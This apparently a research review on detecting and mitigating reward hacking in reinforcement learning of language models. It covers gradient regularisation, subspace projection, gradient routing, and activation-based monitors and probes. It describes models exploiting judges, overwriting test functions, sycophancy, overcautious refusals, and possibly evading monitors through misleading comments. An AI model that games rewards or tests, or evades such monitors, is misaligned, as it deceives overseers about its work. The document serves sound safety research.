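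A test that changed the norm directly gives better evidence. In a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, stronger penalties on the norm led to a lower Bradley-Terry loss, in some cases below its value at the start of training. The KL penalty and the resets never lowered the loss below its starting value. Reducing the norm therefore seems to move training towards responses that the reward model judges more accurately.

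The clearest link between gradient norm and hacking came from training on the GSM8K mathematics problems. A 1.5-billion-parameter judge model was given the correct solution and scored the 0.5-billion-parameter model's answers from 1 to 5. The smaller model learned to exploit the judge by adding excessive brackets and new HTML tags. Its scores rose sharply while its true accuracy fell, and the gradient norm increased as the hacking began.

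Earlier experiments with GPT-2 small linked reward hacking to sharp peaks in reward. The model earned a bonus each time it wrote "Nietzsche" and learned to repeat the name over and over. Moving the weights in the direction of greatest curvature showed that the hacking models were on taller peaks than models trained without the bonus. Very close to the trained weights, the curvature was similar in both groups. The bonus had no upper limit, so the hacking models had more reward to lose, which could account for some of the difference in height.

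### Penalising the norm

Gradient regularisation adds a penalty on the squared gradient norm to the loss. The penalty's own gradient is proportional to Hg, where H is again the Hessian. This matrix is far too large to compute, so Ackermann and colleagues estimate the product in four steps:

1. Compute the batch's loss gradient, g.
2. Temporarily move the weights by εg, with ε = 0.001.
3. Compute the gradient again on the same responses, which gives g′.
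4. Restore the weights and update them with g + γ(g′ − g)/ε, where γ sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose the loss has a curvature of 1 along one weight and 100 along another, and the gradient g is (1, 100). Then (g′ − g)/ε is (1, 10,000). With γ = 0.001, the combined gradient is (1.001, 110). The penalty increases the first entry by 0.1% and the second by 10%, so it mainly affects weights along which the loss curves sharply.

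Computing the extra gradient takes little time compared with generating responses. In one set of experiments, generating a batch of responses took 7.4 seconds, and the penalty lengthened the update from 0.06 to 0.15 seconds.

The table compares this penalty with a KL penalty. The first three rows show how often GPT-4.1 Nano preferred the model's response to a reference response, and the others show true accuracy on GSM8K.

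| Task and source of reward | Qwen2.5 model size | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions, reward model | 0.5B | 12.8% | 16.9% | 18.5% |
| Instructions, reward model | 1.5B | 21.7% | 27.6% | 29.2% |
| Instructions, reward model | 3B | 44.2% | 52.8% | 59.2% |
| GSM8K, fixed rules | 0.5B | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| GSM8K, model as judge | 0.5B | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
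| GSM8K, model as judge | 1.5B | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

In the last row, accuracy before training was 37.5%, so the model lost nearly all of its ability to solve the problems when trained against the judge without a penalty. The researchers did not tune either penalty for GSM8K, and the gradient-penalty runs used a higher learning rate, so the size of the lead over KL on that task is uncertain. They tuned both penalties for the instruction task. When they repeated the whole procedure three times with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the gradient penalty did better than KL each time, by 1.6 to 3.2 percentage points.

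### Does a large norm identify hacking?

These results support limiting the norm, but they do not show that a threshold on it would detect hacking. A high norm suggests that training may be in a region where the reward is less reliable, but the model may not be exploiting the reward there. The norm also spiked after each reset, when the model was simply learning quickly.

A low norm does not prove that a run is safe either. Ackermann and colleagues warn that their penalty could favour flat but incorrect maxima, in which case monitoring the norm would be misleading, though they did not observe this in their experiments. A planted answer in every prompt could produce such a maximum, because copying it earns the reward however the model words its reasoning. Once every response copies the answer, the gradient from the reward is zero.

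Flatness can also help for reasons unrelated to hacking. *Flat-RLVR* (Kim, Lee and Yoon, 2026) uses sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) to keep a model from concentrating on a few of the correct solutions it can find. SAM moves the weights a fixed distance in the gradient's direction, computes a new gradient there, and uses it to update the original weights. The distance of the first move doesn't depend on the gradient's norm, although SAM has the same aim as penalising that norm.

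### How far the main direction turns

Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, object that these methods do not check the direction of an update. Their preliminary study builds on a finding by Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025) in *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*. Cai and colleagues subtracted a model's original weights from its weights after reinforcement learning and kept only the largest component of each matrix of changes. When they rescaled this component to the size of the full change and added it to the original model, they recovered about 99% of the gain in reasoning on average. The component's direction also changed almost linearly during training.

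The component comes from singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix of weight changes ΔW as a sum:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each u and v has length one, and the singular values σ run from largest to smallest. For an incoming activation h, the first term changes the layer's output by σ₁(v₁ · h)u₁, so v₁ determines which inputs trigger the change and u₁ determines its direction. For example, if σ₁ = 5, u₁ = (0.6, 0.8) and v₁ = (1, 0), the activation (1, 0) changes the output by (3, 4), while (0, 1) does not change it.

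Deng and colleagues compared u₁ at steps 20 and 80, using the absolute value of their cosine similarity. In a clean run, the average was about 0.8 (an angle of 37°) for nearly every type of weight matrix. In a hacking run, it was about 0.6 (53°). In the layers where u₁ turned most, some similarities in the hacking run fell below 0.1 (more than 84°). The gap between the runs was similar when they used the five largest components instead of one.

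This measure depends partly on the size of the updates. The change at step 80 includes the change at step 20, so the angle between them depends on how much the later steps add. If the first 20 steps move the weights by a distance of 1 and the later steps add a perpendicular change of 0.75, the cosine is 0.8. If the later change is 1.33, the cosine is 0.6. A run can therefore appear to turn further because its later updates are larger.

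The timing also limits its use as a warning. In the study's ordinary training run, the proxy reward levelled off near 0.9 within about 50 steps. If the hacking run in the comparison followed the same course, the second measurement came after the hack had taken over.

### Keeping gradients in a trusted subspace

Deng and colleagues used the finding to restrict training. They first train the model for a few supervised steps on clean data and find the K largest output directions of the resulting weight changes. During reinforcement learning, they replace each gradient matrix G with

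G′ = U Λ Uᵀ G

The columns of U are the K trusted directions, and Λ weights each direction by its singular value divided by the sum of all K singular values. Suppose the trusted directions are the first two coordinates, with singular values of 3 and 1, so their weights are 0.75 and 0.25. The method multiplies the first two entries of each gradient column by these weights and removes the third, so (4, 2, 5) becomes (3, 0.5, 0).

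The test used the GRIFT experiments' mathematics environment, which has planted answers. The model was Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, trained on 24,379 problems. The table shows the true reward, measured without the loophole. An epoch is one pass through the training problems.

| Method | Peak | After 1 epoch | After 2 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.505 | 0.190 | 0.00 |
| Gradient regularisation | 0.509 | 0.39 | 0.00 |
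| SAM | 0.525 | 0.44 | 0.00 |
| Projection, K = 1 | 0.522 | 0.516 | 0.514 |
| Projection, K = 5 | 0.530 | 0.518 | 0.529 |
| Projection, K = 10 | 0.541 | 0.532 | 0.510 |

Gradient regularisation and SAM delayed the collapse but did not prevent it. With projection, the true reward stayed above 0.5. The model with K = 1 did not reach the hacking regime within 400 steps, and the models with K = 5 and K = 10 did not reach it until about step 200. The published batch settings imply that two epochs take roughly 190 steps, so the table ends at about that point.

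The direction of the projection may not explain all of this benefit. In a matrix with 2,048 rows, projecting a randomly oriented gradient onto one direction keeps only about 2% of its norm, and projecting it onto ten keeps about 7% before weighting. This restriction could delay hacking by slowing all learning. Projecting onto a random subspace of the same size would test this, but the published comparison doesn't include one.

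The projection also leaves v unrestricted, so a hack could change the output in a trusted direction but respond to a different input, such as the planted answer.

### Training without a clean reference

The method requires clean examples at the start, which developers may not have if they don't know about the loophole. If the warm-up data contains the same loophole, the trusted subspace may include directions associated with exploiting it, and the projection would keep them. Measuring how far a run turns also requires a clean baseline. Even the clean run turned by about 37°, so a threshold for suspicion would have to come from other clean runs with a similar model and task.

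Supervised steps may also be a poor guide to reinforcement learning. Cai and colleagues found neither the dominant component nor the linear path in models trained by supervised fine-tuning, and those models' updates were 10 to 100 times larger than those from reinforcement learning. Deng and colleagues' results suggest that a supervised subspace can still help, but Cai and colleagues' findings do not explain why.

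One possible solution is to update the trusted directions during training, and Deng and colleagues mention early positive results with this. These updates could let the model learn skills that the warm-up did not cover, but if hacking had already begun, they could add the hack's directions to the trusted set.

Another option is to separate suspicious updates instead of blocking them. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu et al., 2026) adds two adapters to a model. Responses that a monitor flags as hacks update only one adapter, while other responses update both. After training, developers delete the adapter that the flagged responses updated. The paper tests this method, called routing, on a number puzzle that Qwen3-8B could cheat on by altering the test code. The monitor recognised only one kind of hack. When flagged responses were penalised instead,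 the model learned another kind and used it about 26% of the time. With routing, hacking of all kinds fell to nearly zero after the adapter was deleted. Deleting the adapter after training without routing left a hack rate of about 22%.

This method needs a monitor that catches some of the hacks, but not a clean run. A direction could in principle replace the monitor.

### A placebo vector that worked equally well

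A smaller experiment tried this with Qwen3-4B on programming problems. The model could cheat by writing its own version of the function that tested its solutions. The experimenter computed a "hacking vector" by averaging the difference between the model's activations for cheating and clean solutions. During routing, this vector determined which responses updated the disposable adapter.

As controls, the experimenter also tried a random direction and a vector for the difference between vampires and werewolves. The table shows how often the final model hacked.

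| Direction used for routing | Hack rate |
|---|---|
| Cheating versus clean solutions | 0.000 |
| Vampires versus werewolves | 0.000 |
| Random | 0.094 |
| No routing | 0.323 |

Vampires and werewolves have nothing to do with cheating at programming, so the explanation for the vector's success lay in the training data rather than in the vector's meaning. To save time, the experimenter had added about four ready-made hacks, but no ready-made honest solutions, to each batch for the first 30 steps. The model wrote the other 28 or so responses itself. Routing could therefore succeed by separating text the model had written from text it had not.

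A random direction alone would have been a misleading control, because a vector may beat it only by lying where activations vary. Activations vary mostly along a limited number of directions, and a vector built from any two contrasting sets of texts tends to lie among them. A random direction lies mostly outside them. If most of the variation is in 50 of 4,096 dimensions, those dimensions contain only about 1% of a random vector's squared length on average.

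Even the advantage over the random direction is uncertain. Each of the experiment's plotted evaluations used 32 test problems. If the table's figures did too, there were three hacks with the random direction and none with the others. A split this uneven between two groups of 32 would occur about one time in four if the true rates were equal.

Placebo directions can also work in activation steering. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) compared vectors of equal norm. In a Qwen model, the vector for the intended task had an effect of 0.54, compared with 0.61 to 0.67 for three unrelated but structured vectors and 0.18 for a random vector. In a Llama model, the intended vector had an effect of 0.82, and none of the four alternatives exceeded 0.09. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) found that the effect was similarly specific to the intended vectors across 109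 steering settings. Their average gain was 0.124, while vectors of equal norm and vectors made from shuffled labels had almost none.

Deng and colleagues restrict the weight updates instead of sorting responses, so the placebo result does not refute their work. It does suggest testing their method with a subspace from clean training on an unrelated subject as a control. If that delayed hacking just as well, the trusted directions would not need to represent honest mathematics.

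### When the model wrote all the responses

The experimenter then removed the ready-made hacks and tested whether various directions could classify the model's own responses, measured by F0.5, a version of F1 that gives more weight to precision. Precision matters here because deleting the adapter also discards whatever the model learned from honest responses sent there by mistake. A detector with a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.3 scores 0.64, while one with a precision of 0.3 and a recall of 0.9 scores 0.35.

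The table shows the scores for directions from hand-written pairs of solutions, model-written pairs, the placebo, and the true labels. Each column gives the scores for vectors taken from a different place in the model.

| Basis of the direction | Residual stream | Weight gradients | Inside the adapter | Adapter output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written pairs | 0.37 | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.28 |
| Model-written pairs | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.45 |
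| Placebo | 0.26 | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| True labels | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.35 | 0.30 |

No direction found without true labels scored above 0.45. For weight gradients, the placebo beat the hand-written pairs and came close to the model-written ones. Full training runs confirmed that the vectors were not precise enough for routing. The model-written pairs beat the true labels in the last two columns, so the method used to compute the directions was not always the best, and a better linear detector may exist.

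The hacking vector was somewhat more useful for setting the adapters' initial weights. The experimenter started one adapter in the hacking direction and the other in the opposite direction, then trained both on every response. Deleting the first adapter reduced the hack rate from 0.529 to 0.195. But swapping the two directions still gave a final hack rate of 0.22, so most of the reduction may not have depended on which adapter started in the hacking direction.

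## Can activation norms or activation directions reveal reward hacking?

Activation norms and activation directions can both reveal reward hacking, but researchers have mostly tested them on different kinds of hacking. When the reward came from a learned reward model, the activation norm in the language model's last layer fell alongside repetitive, overcautious or irrelevant answers. On programming tasks where the model could tamper with the tests, directions and trained probes separated hacks from honest solutions very well. No published study appears to have compared the two signals on the same responses.

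### Energy loss in the last layer

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to earn high scores from a reward model trained on people's preferences. Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF*, looked for signs of reward hacking in the language model's activations during this training. They call the L1 norm of an activation its energy, and define the energy loss of a layer as

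energy loss = ‖h_in‖₁ − ‖h_out‖₁

h_in is the activation that enters the layer and h_out is the activation that leaves it. If (3, −4, 5) enters and (2, −1, 4) leaves, the L1 norms are 12 and 7, so the energy loss is 5. The energy loss for a whole response is the average over its tokens.

The researchers used PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard RLHF algorithm, to train four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on two tasks: chatting as an assistant and summarising Reddit posts. Energy loss in the last layer gradually rose in all four models on both tasks. Earlier layers showed less consistent patterns.

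GPT-4 labelled chat responses as hacks if they contained a lot of irrelevant material, refused a harmless request or kept repeating an idea. Its labels matched those of human experts for 97.5% of a sample of 200 responses. Energy loss was generally higher after RLHF, and it increased more for hacks than for other responses.

GPT-4 could not reliably label hacked summaries, so the researchers labelled them using outliers in the activations of a reward model called InfoRM. The summarisation result therefore mainly shows that two activation-based signals agree, although InfoRM's labels matched human judgements for 95% of 200 summaries.

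For chat, the paper shows histograms but reports no AUROC or false-alarm rate for individual responses. It also does not compare hacks with normal responses of the same length, or test energy loss against a directional probe. Length is a concern because repetition, which can lengthen a response, is one of the criteria for a hack. Averaging over tokens stops energy loss from growing simply because a response is longer, but late tokens may have different norms from early ones.

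### Does the theory explain the signal?

Miao and colleagues argue that high energy loss limits how much a response can depend on its prompt. They measure this dependence by mutual information, I(X;Y), which is zero if the prompt X gives no information about the response Y. Their theorem is

I(X;Y) ≤ E[(energy loss + α)²] / (2σ²) + log √(2πσ²)

E is the average over prompts, σ is a positive constant, and α is the average of ‖h_out‖₁ minus the average of ‖h_in‖₁. When energy loss is below −α, increasing energy loss brings the squared term closer to zero and lowers the limit on mutual information. When energy loss is above −α, increasing it raises the limit, and the researchers leave open how this affects relevance.

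This condition excludes many of the cases that matter, because −α is the average energy loss. A hack with unusually high energy loss would tend to be above that average, where the theorem does not predict lower relevance. The squared term also averages to the variance of the energy loss, so the limit does not change if every response's energy loss rises equally. For example, energy losses of 4, 5 and 6 give the same limit as losses of 14, 15 and 16.

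The proof also does not establish the limit for activations that vary continuously, because it treats a probability density that is infinitely high at one point as if it never exceeded 1.

A direct measurement better supports a link between excessive energy loss and irrelevant answers. The researchers computed how much the prompt lowers the response's perplexity, as a share of its perplexity without the prompt. If the prompt lowers perplexity from 20 to 5, the score is 0.75. In three models, responses with excessive energy loss had lower scores. This does not show that the change in norm causes irrelevant answers.

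Energy loss rose largely because ‖h_out‖₁ fell. Models such as Llama and Mistral normalise the last activation before they compute token probabilities, so shrinking it without changing its direction would not change the text. The fall in norm would then be a side effect of whatever changed the responses.

As with Korun's GPT-2 results, the measurement may also reflect direction if the researchers used activations that the Hugging Face library stored after this normalisation. Such activations have nearly equal L2 norms but can differ in L1 norm. For example, (5, 0) and (3, 4) both have an L2 norm of 5, but their L1 norms are 5 and 7. A falling L1 norm would then mean that the activation had become concentrated in fewer entries. The paper defines a layer's output as the output of a transformer block, which suggests that the researchers measured activations before normalisation, but it does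 not describe the code used for the measurement.

### Penalising energy loss

EPPO, short for energy loss-aware PPO, subtracts a penalty from the reward r:

new reward = r − η × |energy loss before RLHF − current energy loss|

The researchers compute the first energy loss in advance for each prompt. With η = 35, the best setting for Llama 3 8B in chat, a difference of 0.02 lowers the reward by 0.7. The penalty applies to changes in either direction, but in practice it restrains increases.

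The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred the responses of a Llama 3 8B model trained with EPPO to those of models trained with PPO. Each cell lists EPPO's wins, then its losses. The remaining comparisons were ties.

| Test | Against ordinary PPO | Against PPO with a KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 76%, 7% | 59%, 11% |
| Harmlessness | 78%, 10% | 46%, 21% |
| General instructions | 68%, 12% | 51%, 20% |
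| Reddit summaries | 66%, 13% | 57%, 18% |

Human judges also preferred EPPO to PPO with a KL penalty, by 49% to 19% on general instructions. EPPO's advantage was smaller for Mistral 7B on harmlessness, where it won 36% of comparisons with the KL version and lost 34%.

EPPO also beat length-penalized PPO, by 58% to 16% on general instructions with Llama 3 8B. This suggests that limiting energy loss does more than shorten responses. This comparison does not show how well energy loss would identify a hack among responses of equal length.

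### Outliers in a reward model

A later detector from the same research group uses the reward model's activations instead of the language model's. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, train InfoRM to compress each response into a latent vector. The training keeps information that helps predict human preferences and penalises the rest. The detector then has four steps:

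1. Compute latent vectors for responses from the language model before reinforcement learning.
2. Estimate their mean and covariance.
3. Compute the squared Mahalanobis distance from that mean for each response written during or after reinforcement learning.
4. Flag a response if fewer than 1% of the earlier responses should be as far away.

The last step assumes a Gaussian distribution. For a latent vector with 128 entries, the squared distance would average 128, and the threshold would be about 168. The method also transforms the vectors to make hacks easier to distinguish and removes unusual responses from the reference data, so the 1% is not a measured false-alarm rate.

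When an ordinary reward model supplied the reward, the share of flagged responses stayed low early in training and then rose sharply. The detector needs examples of normal responses but no labelled hacks.

Miao and colleagues also compared three distance measures on responses from Llama 2 7B. Reward-hacking responses formed a group separate from normal responses under Mahalanobis distance, but the two overlapped heavily under Euclidean distance, which treats all directions equally. Cosine distance was close to zero for nearly every response.

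The useful signal was therefore an unusual change in directions where normal responses vary little. Mahalanobis distance depends on both the size and the direction of that change. As with Korun's directional measures, a linear probe could still work even though cosine distance failed, because cosine distance measured only closeness to the average normal response.

The result also depended on how the reward model was trained. Compression made the latent vectors more useful for detecting hacks, but in an ordinary reward model, outliers did not reliably correspond to hacks. Someone monitoring an existing reward model therefore cannot assume that its outliers indicate hacking.

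### Movement along a preference direction

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, test a more explicitly directional idea. For each prompt, they take the reward model's activations for a response that people preferred and one they rejected. They scale the difference to length one and call it the local preference direction. They measure the cosine similarity C between this direction and the change in activations from the rejected response to a new one.

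C is 1 if the new response moved straight along the preference direction and 0 if it moved at right angles to it.

The method looks for responses that earn more than the preferred response without moving in this direction:

suspicion = (1 − C) × excess reward

The excess reward is measured relative to the gap between the rewards of the preferred and rejected responses. If those responses earn rewards of 2 and 1, respectively, and a new response earns 4, the excess is 2. The new response's suspicion score is 2 if C is 0, and 0 if C is 1.

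Beigi and colleagues use this score to select examples of hacks for training the final detector, a small nonlinear classifier called the Auditor that reads the reward model's activation. At the same time, they train another language model, the Hacker, to earn high rewards and avoid detection.

The researchers tested how much the Auditor relied on the preference direction by using honest responses that aligned poorly with it and hacks that aligned well. The table shows AUROCs averaged over three kinds of hacking: sycophancy (agreeing with users at the expense of accuracy), excessive length and cheating on code tests.

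| Detector | Ordinary test | Reversed alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Preference direction alone | 0.64 | 0.43 |
| Auditor, hacks selected by direction | 0.70 | 0.57 |
| Auditor, hacks selected by excess reward | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| Auditor, hacks selected by both | 0.82 | 0.79 |

The preference direction was a weak detector even on the ordinary test, and it did worse than chance on the reversed one. It was mainly useful for choosing better training examples. The Auditor can use both the norm and the direction of the activation, so its success does not show which one contains the signal.

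A plot in the paper appears to show a much clearer separation between hacks and honest responses along the preference direction among high-reward responses. But for code, the plot contains 303 hacks and only two honest responses, too few to estimate a false-alarm rate.

### A shortcut direction for programming tasks

*From Rebound to Remedy* (Wu and Tang, 2026) reports the strongest result for a single direction. Wu and Tang trained Phi-4-mini and Llama 3.2 3B on programming problems and let the models overwrite the function that tested their code. The models learned to replace real tests with print statements that could not fail.

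Wu and Tang built a shortcut direction from 60 pairs of sentences about subjects other than programming. In one pair, the first sentence proposes closing support tickets without solving the problem, because the metric counts closures, and the second proposes solving the problem. The direction is the average difference between the activations for the two kinds of sentence. In all 20 further pairs, the shortcut sentence scored higher on this direction than its partner.

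The researchers rebuilt the direction after training with and without the loophole. The rebuilt directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.99 with the original. Reinforcement learning had therefore barely changed how the models represented these sentences, though this alone does not show that the direction detects hacks.

Projecting activations onto the shortcut direction separated hacks from other responses with an AUROC of 0.970, while directions for verbosity, formality and code style scored between 0.51 and 0.57. Directions for deception and awareness of being evaluated tracked hacking less closely than the shortcut direction did.

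The score is a dot product, so it also depends on the activation's norm. The norm is unlikely to fully explain the result, because the control directions performed close to chance on the same activations. A test on unit-length activations would show how much the norm contributes.

The shortcut score may partly identify responses from late in training rather than hacks themselves. Average scores rose as hacking spread, and the published distributions cover the whole run. Comparing hacks and honest solutions from the same checkpoint would remove the difference in training stage. In the smaller routing experiment with Qwen3-4B, directions built without true labels performed much worse.

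### Probes trained on hacks

A probe trained on labelled examples can learn the direction that best separates hacks from legitimate code. *Steering RL Training*, a benchmark published on LessWrong in December 2025, trained such a probe for Qwen3-4B. The model could again overwrite its test function. Before reinforcement learning, the probe had an AUROC of 0.99 on held-out responses.

The examples included three loopholes and varied function names, so the probe could not succeed just by recognising one name. But the hacked responses came from models that had already learned to hack, while the activations came from the base model reading those responses. This differs from monitoring a model as its own behaviour and weights change. The probe's accuracy was about 80% during training with a penalty. Accuracy and AUROC are different measures, so comparing them does not show the size of the decline.

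Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *HACKTRACE*, trained monitors on a much larger collection of programming attempts by Qwen3-8B. One version joins the activations from two layers, normalises the result and gives each token a linear score, then averages the eight highest scores in the response. Multiplying both activations by the same number does not affect the score, but changing the norm of one layer relative to the other can.

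The combined HACKTRACE monitor, which uses activations along with features of the finished code and tests, had an AUROC of 0.997. Jiang and colleagues computed the AUROC separately for each programming problem and averaged the results, so differences in difficulty between problems cannot explain the high score. But the score does not show how well activations alone would detect reward hacking.

Attempted hacks count as positive examples even when they fail. For example, a model may delete one test and still fail another. If only successful hacks were labeled positive, a monitor would learn to treat that response as negative, even though the model attempted the same kind of cheating.

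The training prompts explicitly permitted shortcuts because Qwen3-8B rarely took them otherwise. The detectors still had AUROCs of 0.96 to 1.00 on prompts without this permission, which makes it less likely that they had merely learned to recognise the permission.

How researchers label examples can also limit what a probe learns. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) compares activations from a model fine-tuned on hacks with those from a model fine-tuned on ordinary instructions. Jiang and colleagues point out that the paper's labels identify which model wrote a response, not whether it contains a hack. A classifier could therefore succeed by recognising the effects of fine-tuning.

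### Chat responses and tampered tests

The evidence for energy loss comes from chat and summarisation, where a hack often affects most of the response. An overcautious refusal, for example, can be irrelevant throughout. A programming hack may take only a few lines, so averaging over the whole response can dilute its signal. If energy loss rises by 10 on 20 tokens of a 600-token response, the average rises by only 0.33. HACKTRACE avoids much of this dilution by using the eight highest token scores.

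The proposed link between energy loss and relevance to the prompt also fits chat better than coding. Code that overwrites the test function named in a prompt depends closely on that prompt, so there is no clear reason to expect high energy loss.

Neither energy loss nor the shortcut direction has published results in both settings. Adversarial Reward Auditing covers both chat and code, but it uses a learned reward model throughout. Its Auditor transferred well between sycophancy and excessive length (AUROC 0.75 to 0.77), but much less well to or from code (0.55 to 0.62). Reward hacks may therefore lack a common signature that a detector can learn from a single setting.

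The programming results also concern hacks that leave evidence in the code, so they do not show that a probe would catch a silently copied answer. The labelled activation classifier in the GRIFT experiments performed poorly on such hacks.

### Training against the signal

A detector can become less reliable when its score affects the reward, because a model can lower the score either by hacking less or by hacking in ways the detector misses. Training can also favour hacking over a failed honest attempt when the detector misses some hacks. In *Steering RL Training*, a successful hack received a reward of 3.5 and a failed honest solution usually received 0.5. If a monitor catches 90% of hacks and reduces their reward to 0.5, the average reward for a hack is still 0.8.

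The activation probe nevertheless worked well as a penalty. The final models from all three penalty runs hacked 0% of the time. When the experimenters instead discarded flagged responses, the model learned to hack in one of three runs. Discarding a response doesn't train the model to avoid it, and many false alarms leave few honest responses to learn from.

In the benchmark's monitored runs where hacking took over, accuracy fell by about 16 percentage points. In one run with the probe, later responses had more comments, including some that explained the code inaccurately. These comments may have helped the responses evade detection, but there were too few runs to separate evasion from other changes in the responses.

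HACKTRACE reports more encouraging results. With strong penalties, the share of passing solutions that cheated fell from 82–91% to 1–5%, and detection stayed accurate as the model changed. Training against an activation signal therefore need not destroy the signal, at least for these tasks and this amount of training.

Wu and Tang reduced the reward of responses with above-average shortcut scores. In their more successful version, the new reward is

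r × (1 − α × σ(z))

Here z is the number of standard deviations by which a response's score exceeds its group's average, and σ(z) is again 1/(1 + e^−z). The change applies only when z is positive. When α = 1, a hack with z = 1 has its reward cut from 3.5 to 0.94, which is still more than the 0.5 for code that runs but fails the tests. When α = 2, its reward falls to −1.62. This helps explain why Phi-4-mini's hack rate was 84.0% with α = 1 but 24.9% with α = 2. Without the penalty, it was 99.9%.

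The penalty compares responses only within a group, so a hack with a below-average shortcut score keeps its full reward. If every response is a hack, training favours the hacks that the direction detects least well. Wu and Tang report the final hack rates but not whether the direction stayed as accurate during training.

The best check on energy loss is a judge that does not use activations. EPPO reduced the number of responses that GPT-4 labelled as hacks and improved the models' win rates, so it did more than lower energy loss. Its penalty affects the weights only through the probabilities of whole responses. In a model that normalises its last activation, rescaling that activation does not change those probabilities, so EPPO does not directly train the model to hide hacks this way. A method that sent gradients through the energy loss could do so.
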